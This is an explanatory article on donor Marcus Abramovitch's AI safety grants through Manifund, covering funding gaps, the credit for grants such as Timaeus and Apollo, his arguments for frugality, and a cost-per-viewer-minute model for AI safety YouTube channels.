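# Marcus Abramovitch on cost-effectiveness and funding gaps in AI safety

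## 2023: the first budget for AI safety grants

Marcus Abramovitch is a donor and former professional poker player who funds AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. He makes his grants through Manifund, a US charity and website that publishes each grant with the reasons for it. His Manifund profile, *Marcus Abramovitch*, lists him as managing partner of AltX, a hedge fund that trades cryptocurrency, and mentions that he was previously a chemistry PhD student. He is "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work to donate the proceeds. The idea comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. He thinks AI currently poses the greatest existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He also worries more than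 most people in the movement about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the long-term treatment of animals.

The money Abramovitch gave away in 2023 came from Manifund, which gave him $50,000 that summer and another $50,000 a few weeks later. He spent nearly all of it on eight grants.

### The funders and the regrantors

A researcher with an AI safety project in 2023 could turn to three established funders. The largest was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also made grants to organisations working on existential risk. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16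 million over sixteen months, or about $37,000 each.

Whether $50,000 matters beside sums like these depends on the effect of the marginal dollar, meaning the next one given, which can differ a good deal from the average effect of all the dollars before it. A project with no money may need $25,000 to exist, while the same sum may make little difference to one that already has $2 million. So a small donor wants to find a funding gap, meaning worthwhile work that existing donors are not paying for. If a larger funder would have paid three months later anyway, the small donor's money lets the work start three months sooner and frees the larger funder's money for other uses.

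Manifund designed its regranting programme to find such gaps. A donor gives money to Manifund, a charity, and divides it among regrantors, who each make grants at their own discretion, without a committee. Manifund expected most grants to begin with a conversation and to go through in under two weeks. The regrantor writes a public explanation, and Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission. Manifund publishes the names, sums and write-ups so that regrantors build a track record. It refers applicants who need privacy to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy. The model came from the FTX Future Fund, which moved about $100 million this way in six months before the crypto exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Manifund started with about $2 million and 14 unpaid regrantors.

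Some readers of the announcement had doubts. One, who had made grants for the LTFF, thought he did his best work in a team and liked how the fund averaged several people's scores. Another asked whether Manifund was just picking people it knew and liked. Austin Chen, who ran the programme, invited the critics to judge the grants themselves, which the public write-ups make possible.

### What he wanted to fund

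Abramovitch told applicants in advance what he was looking for. He would rather fund direct work on a problem, such as detecting deception in AI systems, than someone's training as a safety researcher or an organisation that teaches other researchers, because he thinks working on a problem turns up information that just thinking about it does not. He thinks a very smart person who shares his values and has the right incentives is a better bet than a good starting idea. He also believes EA funders exaggerate the harm a project might do and therefore take too few risks. With incentives in mind, he suggested to one applicant who wanted to change careers that a six-month loan would suit better than a grant.

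Two of these preferences were in some tension in 2023, when many of the capable people Abramovitch found were doing research on laptops. He would fund a capable person from his own network even when he could not properly assess the research, but he also said he would sooner fund a group building refuges on islands than someone doing research on a laptop for a year.

| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom, independent interpretability research | $25,000 |
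| Experiments on framings and branding for EA and longtermism | $16,650 |
| Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple, activation steering with brain data | $15,000 |
| Developmental interpretability (later Timaeus) | $10,000 |
| Apollo Research | $9,999 |
| Forecasts of AI governance policies | $9,000 |
| Kunvar Thaman, sparse autoencoders | $8,500 |
| New research directions in prosaic AI alignment | $4,800 |
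| **Total** | **$98,949** |

When Abramovitch gave Bloom $25,000, he wrote that this was already half of his budget. He had received only $50,000 by then, and a second deposit later brought the total to $100,000. His eight grants and the $1,051 that later went back to Manifund add up to exactly that total. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* explains the second deposit as recognition of the "excellent regrants" he had initiated. Manifund rewarded these choices about a month into the programme, before anyone could see their results.

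He also gave $1 to a pilot of electrical stunners for farmed shrimp, which Manifund reported he considered among the most exciting unfunded opportunities in animal welfare. By his figures, the charity behind it helped 4,000 shrimp per dollar per year. He gave only a token amount because the donor had intended the money for longtermist work (work aimed at how the far future goes), and he thought it wrong to spend it on anything else. In the same write-up, he complained that too much marginal money goes to starting new charities and too little to scaling up proven ones. His own AI safety grants, however, went mostly to people and projects that were just starting.

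Abramovitch's second-largest grant, $16,650 to test how people respond to EA and longtermist branding, fits his criteria least well because it did not fund direct work on a risk and he had not met the team. He relied on recommendations, chiefly from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. He thought somebody had to find out how people respond to the branding, but worried that readers would put too much confidence in the results. The sum is not a round number because he gave whatever he had left.

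### Betting on people

Joseph Bloom worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internals. Abramovitch argued for funding him because he maintained a leading software package in the field, taught on a training programme, and was the top choice of Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, in a shared pool of funding applications. Abramovitch's only worry was that Bloom was young and might do better under a mentor. A private donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave another $25,000, which brought the project to its minimum funding.

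Bloom's proposed research, on how goals are represented inside small models trained to act in a simulated grid world, did not go especially well. In his progress report, Manifund's *Independent researcher*, he described several negative results, slower progress than he had expected, and one publication in which he and a colleague found and manipulated the model's internal picture of its surroundings. He did not feel he had "moved the needle" on alignment. He then asked his two funders if he could switch to sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, which people can often interpret. They agreed, and he built his own software library for training them. Abramovitch, who received monthly updates, scored the grant "10/10".

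Bloom's later record supports the funder's score more than Bloom's own modest assessment. Manifund (2026) credits him with releasing SAE Lens, a widely used library for this technique, and with partnering with Google DeepMind on a related project, and says he is now model transparency lead at the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant is a strong example of backing a person over an idea, since the idea changed within months. It is a weaker example of backing someone to work alone, because by the time of the switch Bloom was working under Nanda's supervision in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. This was roughly what Abramovitch had thought Bloom might need.

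Researchers had shown that adding a vector to a language model's internal activations could steer its output. Thiergart and Dalrymple wanted to know whether a simple mapping could connect human brain states to those activations. They planned to scan 25 volunteers, then test whether the data could steer a model towards a particular person's attitudes or help train models to judge outputs more as humans do. Abramovitch wrote on the project's Manifund page, *Activation vector steering with BCI*, that he did not have nearly enough background in alignment or neurotechnology to judge the work, and that this was "far more of a bet on the people than on the project".

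The full budget was $244,000. Abramovitch gave $15,000, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and fellow regrantor, matched it. Together they covered about 12% of the budget. When Abramovitch asked for news in early 2024, the work had not started because the team had never raised the minimum it needed. Thiergart was keeping the money in her account while she decided whether to raise more, change the project or return the funds. Abramovitch praised her honesty and remained "bullish" on her.

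He was probably right about her. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile from Oxford's AI governance initiative (AIGI), she went on to found and lead a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and now directs a task force on security for AI labs. Manifund (2025) made her a regrantor too. But the $15,000 did not cause any of this, because it sat unspent in an account. Abramovitch had expected a few more people to contribute, but they did not. A project with a high minimum cost gains nothing from an extra dollar until enough other money arrives, and a funder's good judgment of character does not solve that problem.

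Abramovitch makes his fullest case for small donors in explaining his grant to Kunvar Thaman. In *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, Thaman proposed to study how the features that such autoencoders find combine into complex behaviour. He asked for $15,000, mostly for computing. Abramovitch was the only donor, and his $8,500 covered the computing and a very low salary. He guessed that the grant would buy perhaps ten times as much interpretability research per dollar as most proposals he saw. His main reason, though, was that he knew from many conversations how smart Thaman was and doubted that other funders could see it yet, so he was "pretty uniquely able" to make the grant.

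This is a good argument, because a friend may have known an applicant for a year, and an institution that reads hundreds of applications cannot have known every applicant that long. But it describes only a small part of what Abramovitch did with his budget. When Abramovitch funded Bloom, Nanda's endorsement was already public. Reviewers in the shared application pool had praised Thiergart. Abramovitch topped up the $4,800 alignment project after Nanda and another researcher endorsed it. In most of these cases he acted quickly on what other people already thought, which is useful but different from knowing something they did not. Thaman's grant rests most clearly on private knowledge, and as of December 2025 he had posted no progress report on its page. That isn't evidence of failure, but it means the argument's best example has no public result.

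Abramovitch was sceptical of independent researchers. Commenting on Apollo Research, he said donors should be wary of funding them until organisations like Apollo were fully funded, "with rare exceptions". In Thaman's write-up he conceded that independent alignment work without a mentor has a poor track record. Yet Bloom and Thaman together received $33,500, about a third of everything he gave, while Apollo received a tenth. Timing explains part of this, since he committed the money to Bloom before he wrote the comment on Apollo. A better defence is that extra money mattered more to Thaman, who had no other donors, than to Apollo, which had some. That defence is sound, but it leaves the rule about independent researchers with very little effect on which grants to make.

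Manifund's broader argument for part-time grantmakers is that everyone's network and expertise are limited, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, agrees at least that grantmakers are scarce. It says staff time is its main constraint, and its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells applicants that a new hire would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Matching $30 million would take 300 regrantors with Abramovitch's 2023 budget. Regranting therefore does little to help move large sums, but it can still reach an $8,500 project whose proposal no one at a large foundation has time to read.

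### Apollo, Timaeus and the question of credit

Abramovitch's two best-known grants went to groups that other people funded more heavily. Apollo Research launched in May 2023 to test AI models for deception and study their internals. The Manifund proposal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, included experiments to measure deception and its component concepts. Abramovitch admired the team and thought it could one day absorb more than $20 million a year. His $9,999 was about 3% of the $310,249 that Apollo first drew from its Manifund account. The other main backers were Hubinger and another regrantor, Tristan Hume.

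Abramovitch did not understand why SFF and Open Philanthropy had not funded Apollo Research in full. One possibility he suggested was that they were saving their money and letting others give instead. If so, his grant mostly saved them $9,999. Apollo already had $2 million from the two funders, which is why Manifund calls this success "less exciting", and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a further $2,178,700. Apollo has since grown to around forty people and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Abramovitch had also hoped that early donations would keep Apollo a non-profit and keep it from selling audits, but Manifund estimates that it raised about $20 million in 2026 for a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

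The developmental interpretability grant has become the programme's showpiece. The project asked whether neural networks acquire their internal structure in sudden shifts during training, as water does when it freezes, and whether a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory could explain those shifts. Abramovitch wrote that he was not equipped to judge the theory's merits. He liked the team, thought the researchers cheap for their quality, and gave $10,000 to get them past a $125,000 threshold. Four regrantors gave $143,200 in all, with Hubinger as the main funder. Manifund's page for the proposal lists no other money secured at that point, only pending requests to SFF and another fund.

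The group launched as Timaeus in October 2023, and SFF soon made a much larger grant. Abramovitch put it at $500,000, as did *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a Manifund employee's review of past grants, but a later Manifund post gives $455,000. Abramovitch then took the group off his list for the time being, as someone looking for funding gaps should. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* says the 2023 work validated the group's scientific approach. Richardson agreed, while admitting to a shallow understanding of the science. Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), a report on a later grant, is more mixed. It says that some ideas became papers, but that the team never built a planned detector for hidden backdoors in models.

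In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and Manifund began to cite a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving as the sequel to its own $143,200 grant. Coefficient Giving confirms the sum and calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution, first called Sequent, is only partly a continuation of Timaeus, because its founders came from both Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, came from the institute.

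Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) turns this into a rate of return by treating donations like shares in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 the group raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting had cost in total.

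The figure of 53 is too high. Counting only the $108 million base lowers it to 36. The 53 also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. If each yearly round from 2024 to 2026 had sold a fifth of the organisation, the early donors would have kept about half of their original share, and the 53 would become 27. A larger problem is that the figure measures funding. A big grant shows that Coefficient Giving thinks highly of the team, but it does not yet show that the team's work has made anyone safer.

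Abramovitch supplied 7% of the regrantors' money and under 2% of what the group raised that year. At Manifund's rate, his $10,000 would now be worth around $530,000. But Richardson thought the team would probably have found its later funding anyway, and that the regrantors' money let it start several months sooner and with more financial security. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, confirms the earlier start and is "pretty sure" that the public backing also helped with SFF. Manifund attributes that effect to comments by Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, who both knew the field well. Abramovitch had said in public that he could not judge the theory, so SFF could have learned little about it from his support. His fair share of the credit is perhaps 7% of a few months' head start, and less if another regrantor would have covered the last $10,000.

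He has a much stronger claim to credit for Bloom, where he acted first, provided half of the initial $50,000, and agreed to the change of direction that produced the software.

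## Late 2023 to 2025: where money is short and where it is wasted

While Abramovitch was granting Manifund's $100,000 to AI safety projects in 2023, he gave his own money mostly to animal causes. He thought extra money did more good there, and his Manifund budget already let him support longtermist work. He gave away $29,003.98 that year. His official earnings were $45,000, but he also had savings and investment income. Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities, got $8,003.98, largely because changes in Canadian tax law left him few other places to send the money in his charitable account. The Insect Institute, the Shrimp Welfare Project, Animal Ethics and the research group Rethink Priorities got $5,000 each, and the Wild Animal Initiative got $1,000.

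A reader asked whether existential risk still needed a lot more funding. Abramovitch replied that, on the margin, the field had "more than we currently know what to do with". He doubted that many of its organisations were fundamentally short of money, and thought several could be far more frugal and get about the same results.

Michael Dickens, another donor who publishes his reasoning, quoted this comment in 2024 and basically agreed with it, but he thought some existential-risk groups did need more money and were among the most promising. He doubted that technical research would make advanced AI safe in time, so he wanted to fund advocacy to slow or pause AI development. In his rough model, policy donations were about three times as cost-effective as research donations, though he admitted he had made up the inputs and had chosen policy before building the model. In *Where I Am Donating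 in 2025* (2025), he wrote that every group on his tax-deductible list deserved more funding. He and Abramovitch could both be right, since a field can have too much money for some kinds of work but not enough for others.

### Frugality

Abramovitch argued for frugality in a forum discussion about why so few people earn to give. He claimed that a ten-person organisation without catered lunches, generous expenses or large benefits packages could run on $1 million instead of $10 million. Another commenter asked whether he really thought people were being paid $1 million a year. He lowered the $10 million figure to $5-6 million and settled on the claim that many EA organisations could cut their budgets by about half and stay roughly as effective.

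Savings on that scale look possible. One commenter had been quoted $14,000 a month for a four-person office with daily lunch. At that rate, space for ten people would cost $420,000 a year, and ordinary desks at $300 each a month would save $384,000 of that. But nobody in the discussion had evidence that a cheaper organisation would do equally good work.

Abramovitch cared about this partly because fifty ordinary donors can keep a $500,000 organisation going, but a $5 million one needs very rich donors.

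His frugality fits oddly with his view that the field has too much money. If money is plentiful and good people are scarce, an organisation should spend freely to save its people's time. Abramovitch could answer that a dollar saved on AI safety can fund shrimp welfare instead. That answer works for someone who gives across causes, as he does, but not for a donor who will only fund AI safety. Coefficient Giving also gives across causes, but it has drawn the opposite conclusion and encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could spend more, including on computing and on higher salaries to attract top talent.

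### The cost of getting someone else to do it

In August 2025 the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi asked for $40,000 to post one to three AI safety clips a day on TikTok and YouTube for 20 weeks. He would cut the clips from interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. He justified the budget, about $100,000 a year, as what he could earn as a machine-learning engineer in France. A thousand views would cost $4 in his best case of 500,000 views a week, and about $6 in his base case of 325,000. TikTok ads cost $5-15 per thousand views, so the cheapest ads would cost less than his base case.

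On the Manifund page for *Grow an AI Safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, Abramovitch asked whether the project was really full-time work. Trazzi said he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for clips and another two or three editing. He had also underpaid himself on an earlier documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and didn't want to repeat the mistake. Abramovitch still declined. He didn't think non-profit work should pay people their maximum earning potential, and he thought $100,000 a year for reposting clips showed that EA spending had "gotten a bit out of control".

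He said a grantmaker should consider both the impact per dollar and what it would reasonably cost to reproduce the work. He was unsure about the impact of the clips and planned a project to study it. On cost, he was "pretty confident" that he could get four to five times the impact by hiring students or people in poorer countries.

Trazzi replied that a newcomer might need months to build an audience and could fail entirely, and that few people understand both AI and short-form video. Abramovitch accepted that he would have to pay for the warm-up period, but thought the average EA with an interest in the topic could do the job. Drew Spartz, another commenter, disagreed, and ranked Trazzi in the top five of perhaps 100 EAs he had talked to about media work. He also argued that a video 10% better than its rivals might get ten times as many views.

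Abramovitch's estimate leaves out how often a replacement would fail. Suppose a student costs a fifth as much as Trazzi, but only one student in five reaches an audience like his. The funder then gets the same views per dollar on average, but has to find and manage five people. If half the students succeed, the funder gets two and a half times as many views per dollar as with Trazzi. Abramovitch gave no evidence on how often students succeed, and Trazzi's clips drew about 5 million views in the first four weeks, two and a half times his best case, which makes him look harder to replace. Asking what a replacement would cost stops a funder from overpaying for easy work, but a low answer is a good reason to refuse a grant only if the funder can find the replacement.

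Austin Chen gave Trazzi a small sum. He suspected that EA ought to pay people a lot more, and he was sympathetic to treating the grant as late payment for the documentary. He also thought it is often better to let people fund the experiments that excite them than to argue, as EAs sometimes do, as if every grant had one right answer on cost-effectiveness. He mainly doubted whether clips of existing material do much good. Abramovitch apologised for singling Trazzi out when he had the same complaint about many AI safety projects.

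### Three questions for a new fund

Around the same time, Jaeson Booker was seeking $100,000 in pledges to start a fund that would raise money for AI safety outside EA circles. On the fund's Manifund page, *The AI Safety Research Fund*, Abramovitch asked which gaps it would fill that Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF, Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which makes fast grants, did not already cover. He also asked what critical work current donors were neglecting, and which donors Booker was working with who would give to AI safety but currently didn't.

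Booker gave the examples of AI Safety Camp, which had almost shut down for lack of money, and Apart Research, which he said had lost out because LTFF was short of funds and Open Philanthropy had not responded in the expected time. He also argued that depending on a few large donors puts the whole field at risk when one of them collapses, as FTX did, or changes its mind. On the third question, he described the people he hoped to reach, such as wealthy individuals who already worry about AI, but named no donors. Ryan Kidd asked why the new fund wouldn't face the same shortage of money and good grantmakers as the old ones, and suggested that Booker first help an existing fund.

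These are good questions, because a fund that draws on the same donors and pays the same grantees adds little except overhead. But Abramovitch's list made the field look better covered than it was, and Booker was right that there was a gap, whether or not he was the person to fill it. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, most major funders have minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many avoid controversial work or keep to established research areas. LTFF was supposed to fill those gaps, but Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts only 20 LTFF grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, down from 100-200 grants a year. LTFF closed in August 2026, and a new Transformative AI Fund took its place.

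### His own answers in 2025

Manifund gave Abramovitch another $100,000 in 2025, and he committed about $99,000 of it, including $20,000 to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which works on how AI treats animals. On his profile, he calls communicating with the masses about AI the "most high value neglected thing". He gave $5,000 to *Making God*, a documentary for viewers who know little about AI, because he hoped it would bring the subject from specialist forums into everyday conversation.

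The film's makers first budgeted about $293,000. Manifund's *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed* reports that they had raised or secured about $1.6 million by March 2026. In July they announced that the film was fully financed and would be finished by the end of the year. Abramovitch's gift is about 0.3% of the $1.6 million, but it came early, and the makers credit Manifund's donors with getting the project started. If the film reached the 8 million viewers in their conservative forecast, the $1.6 million would come to 20 cents a viewer, but that forecast depends on a streaming service buying the film.

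Abramovitch gave four times as much to a new YouTube channel on progress studies, which looks at what drives human progress. Its creator was writing scripts for a fast-growing AI safety channel, and Abramovitch listed the creator's leaving as a reservation. He funded the move anyway because he thinks people should work on what they want. The grant is hard to reconcile with his claim that mass communication about AI is the most valuable neglected work.

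Another $10,000 went to research on AI scams aimed at older people. Abramovitch hoped the researcher would train a model to detect scam emails, get it into email services, and measure how many people click on scams with and without it. He likes projects that reduce a harm people already suffer, because it is clear fairly soon whether they work. He also wanted the researcher to sell the filter to email providers, but if they would pay for it, the project has another source of money. Abramovitch had once criticized LTFF's grant to the prediction market company Manifold for a similar reason, calling it one of the fund's worst because the company already had investors.

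His largest grant of the year, $24,110, went to Krishna Patel and emptied his balance. Patel was trying to isolate a language model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while keeping its other abilities intact. After a 45-minute call, he was impressed by her clear measures of success and her reasons for working outside a major lab. He expected the grant to turn out like the one to Bloom, and hoped other donors would bring the project's funding to the full $150,000.

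### Matching campaigns and money from outside Open Philanthropy

Abramovitch also gave $7,500 to the Tarbell Center, which trains journalists to cover AI and places them in newsrooms. It was raising $6.4 million, and SFF had promised to match donations up to $200,000, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2025). He thought Tarbell had done the best work in its area, but worried that it was growing too fast and hadn't been very cost-effective, though he had done few calculations. He also disliked matching campaigns and charities trying very hard to get "non-OP dollars" (money from anyone but Open Philanthropy). He called both "a sort of tragedy of the commons", in which charities acting in their own interest leave the group worse off.

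He didn't spell out the argument, but it probably goes like this. If SFF would have given away its $200,000 anyway, the match adds no money to the field and only draws other donors towards Tarbell and away from groups without a match. Once every charity has a match, the advantage disappears, but staff have still spent time on campaigns. The argument fails if SFF would otherwise have kept the money. Dickens views matches more favourably and suggests that donors may especially like groups that have one, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where SFF offered up to $1.3 million.

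The complaint about outside money assumes that Open Philanthropy would cover the full budget. When Abramovitch wondered in 2023 why Open Philanthropy and SFF hadn't fully funded Apollo, one of his guesses was that they were terrified of seeding another organisation that speeds up AI. He also thought Apollo would try to raise as much as it could, and that there was probably a limit to how much it should raise in its first year. But a journalism charity has a good reason to want several funders, since critics can more easily dismiss its reporting if all its money comes from one donor with strong views on AI.

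In September 2026 Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, including Abramovitch's gift. It objected to Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm.

### A rich field with underfunded projects

Abramovitch thinks the field has more money than it can use, and also that Bloom and Patel should have had their full budgets. These views are consistent if a few large funders hold the money and don't have time to look at every small project. That explanation fits Bloom and Thaman well, since they were little known, but it fits Apollo badly because both large funders knew the group and had already given it money.

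In May 2026 a commenter who had helped SFF choose grants raised the same question with Coefficient Giving. He named five groups that could each use another $10 million, including Apollo and Tarbell, and asked why they still weren't fully funded. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the AI teams at Coefficient Giving, replied that some groups want more than one funder, and that money from elsewhere is scarcer. He said other groups had only recently found uses for more money, or were waiting for staff to investigate them, and that some would do too little good per extra dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

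The waiting list supports Abramovitch because it reflects a shortage of staff rather than money. The funding standard counts against him, because Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing "many proposals, even good ones", and a funder with more money than it could use well would have no reason to turn down good work. Money from other sources is also scarce, so a charity that wants to be independent has to work hard for it, which weakens his complaint about Tarbell.

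### How much money there is now

Manifund's figures for AI safety giving are rough, and they count some money twice where one funder gives through another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
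| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AISTOF | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| **Total** | **about $566 million** | **about $1.85 billion** |

Coefficient Giving's own count for 2025 is lower, at $351 million, and covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It committed slightly more than that in August 2026 alone. If the field had more money than it could use in 2023, either it can now use several times as much or funders are wasting a lot. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, but it is judging its own grants.

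Coefficient Giving is limited mainly by staff time, but it is also looking for more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder, more than doubled to over $200 million across all its causes. Outside money is still scarcer, but it is growing faster. In Manifund's table, the total for everyone except Coefficient Giving rises from about $157 million to about $850 million in a year.

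In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Abramovitch expects some Anthropic employees to give a lot, partly because some have signed binding agreements to donate stock, but he doesn't trust the founders to do so. He would count such donations "bottom up", person by person. He also offered to bet at even odds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027.

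Small projects are still short of money. Abramovitch was among the first reviewers for a 2026 programme of small AI safety grants, according to *Find funding fast*. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new initiative it houses, gave $1 million to 33 projects that year, an average of about $30,000. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money in that round. Funding 58 more at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, or a thousandth of what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

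## September 2025: measuring what AI safety videos deliver per dollar

Abramovitch had told Trazzi that he was unsure how much good AI safety clips do. On 12 September 2025, he and Austin Chen published a first attempt at an answer, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which compares about ten channels by how much viewing they produce per dollar. Abramovitch meant it as the start of a "GiveWell for AI safety".

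GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes its reasoning and spreadsheets, so donors who disagree with an assumption can change it and see how the result changes. Abramovitch pointed out that global health and animal charities run randomised trials, compare interventions and check whether their results would have happened anyway. He could find very little of this in public for AI safety. He argued that the field relies on "vague philosophical arguments" that the future could be enormous, so any work on it outweighs almost anything with short-term effects. But even if AI safety is the most important problem, some projects will do more per dollar than others, and donors need figures to identify the better ones. Large funders may have such figures, but outsiders can't check them.

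Abramovitch eventually wanted to compare research, policy work and training programmes too. He began with communication because anyone can watch the output, and with YouTube because it had the easiest numbers to work with. Chen's reason, given in his introduction to the Manifund newsletter version, was that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and he wanted better estimates of what its grants achieve.

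### The formula

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM). A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person, and three weights adjust it for quality:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Abramovitch asked creators for their viewing data. When he got none, a script collected views and video lengths, and he assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average. That assumption looks about right for ordinary YouTube videos, since 80,000 Hours (2025), the careers charity that runs the channel AI in Context, later reported 29% and 35% for its first two long videos. The assumption looks too high for podcasts, since Trazzi's most viewed ones averaged 12%.

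Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person in the world counts as 1, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10, though the normal range is 0.1 to 100. Someone about to die alone after watching would count as 0, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion.

Qf, the fidelity of the message, measures how well a video gets an important point across compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a longstanding AI safety YouTuber. If a donor would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles's average video, its Qf is 1/4. Values normally range from 0.01 to 10.

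Qm is how closely the message matches the evaluator's values, from -1 to 1. A donor who most wants viewers to move into AI safety careers, and cares half as much about pausing AI, would give a call for a pause 0.5. A call to build AI as fast as possible might get -1.

Qf and Qm both depend partly on how much the evaluator cares about the message, so a video on a minor topic can lose points twice. The weights are also personal judgments, and Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own.

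### What counts as a cost

Abramovitch counted people's time as well as cash, and asked unpaid creators what they could earn elsewhere. AI in Context spent $50,750 on its first big video, plus about $75,200 in staff time. Drew Spartz spent $100,000 on his channel AI Species, and counting a year of his own time doubled the total. For the animation channel Rational Animations, Abramovitch first added up public grants and allowed 10% for the rest, which comes to about $3.5 million. The channel then told him the real figure was $4,395,132.

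Abramovitch subtracted revenue from costs, because advertising and sponsorship money shows that people want the videos. This works badly for a channel that covers its costs. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* had cost about $500,000 over two years, including its host's pay, and had earned about the same, so its net cost was zero and its minutes per dollar were infinite. Abramovitch avoided this by valuing the host's time at $250,000 a year, twice what the host had received, which raised the total cost to $750,000 and the net cost to $250,000. He admitted that this "somewhat breaks my formulas". *Cognitive Revolution* ranked near the top, but its exact score depends on how much he added for the host's time.

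### The results

Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar, or two and a half to five hours of quality-adjusted viewing. Abramovitch and Chen found the best results among creators who earn money from their videos, such as AI Species and *Cognitive Revolution*, and among well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Chen had expected making many cheap videos to be the most cost-effective approach, but AI in Context did well while spending over $100,000 on one video, compared with $10,000-20,000 elsewhere.

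For comparison, paying people the global average income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. YouTube advertising costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, which is 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million viewers, which is also about 8 minutes per dollar.

The channels' apparent advantage of about 20 times comes from comparing their quality-weighted figure with an unweighted 8 to 10 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch suggested multiplying the Super Bowl figure by 3 for its mostly American audience, which gives 24. In the comments, he used average incomes to suggest that an American viewer might have a weight of about 7. At that weight, the Super Bowl delivers over 50 QAVM per dollar, and a good channel delivers three to six times as much. The channel's advantage is still clear, especially as the benchmarks leave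 out the cost of making the advertisement.

Chen was more confident in the ranking than in what one QAVM is worth. The ranking doesn't depend, for example, on whose videos are the reference. If Anthropic's videos replaced Miles's, as a newsletter reader proposed, every channel's Qf would be multiplied by the same number, which would change only the "150 to 300".

### Robert Miles's numbers

Abramovitch could not reach Miles, so he estimated the figures himself. Grant records showed that the Long-Term Future Fund had given Miles about $300,000 over three years. Miles had been making videos for about ten years, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Abramovitch's script calculated 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 per dollar.

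Miles saw the post four days later and thought both numbers were wrong. His channel's real total was 46.4 million minutes. His many appearances on Computerphile, a separate channel about computing, added an estimated 97.3 million, for a total of 143.7 million. He did not think his funding could have reached $1 million, and when he checked, he found only about $300,000.

| Viewer-minutes counted | Per dollar at $1 million | Per dollar at $300,000 |
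|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate, 31.6 million | 32 | 105 |
| Miles's own channel, 46.4 million | 46 | 155 |
| With Computerphile, 143.7 million | 144 | 479 |

The estimates range from 32 to 479, a fifteenfold difference even without any disagreement about quality. Under Abramovitch's rules, 479 is too high, because Miles paid for his early work himself and the $300,000 cost figure excludes that time. Chen explained that the $1 million figure was meant to include it. However, a commenter noted that some of the fund's money had gone to Miles's other projects. Neither figure includes Computerphile's filming and editing costs. If $1 million is about right for Miles's time, the best estimate is 144, four and a half times the published one.

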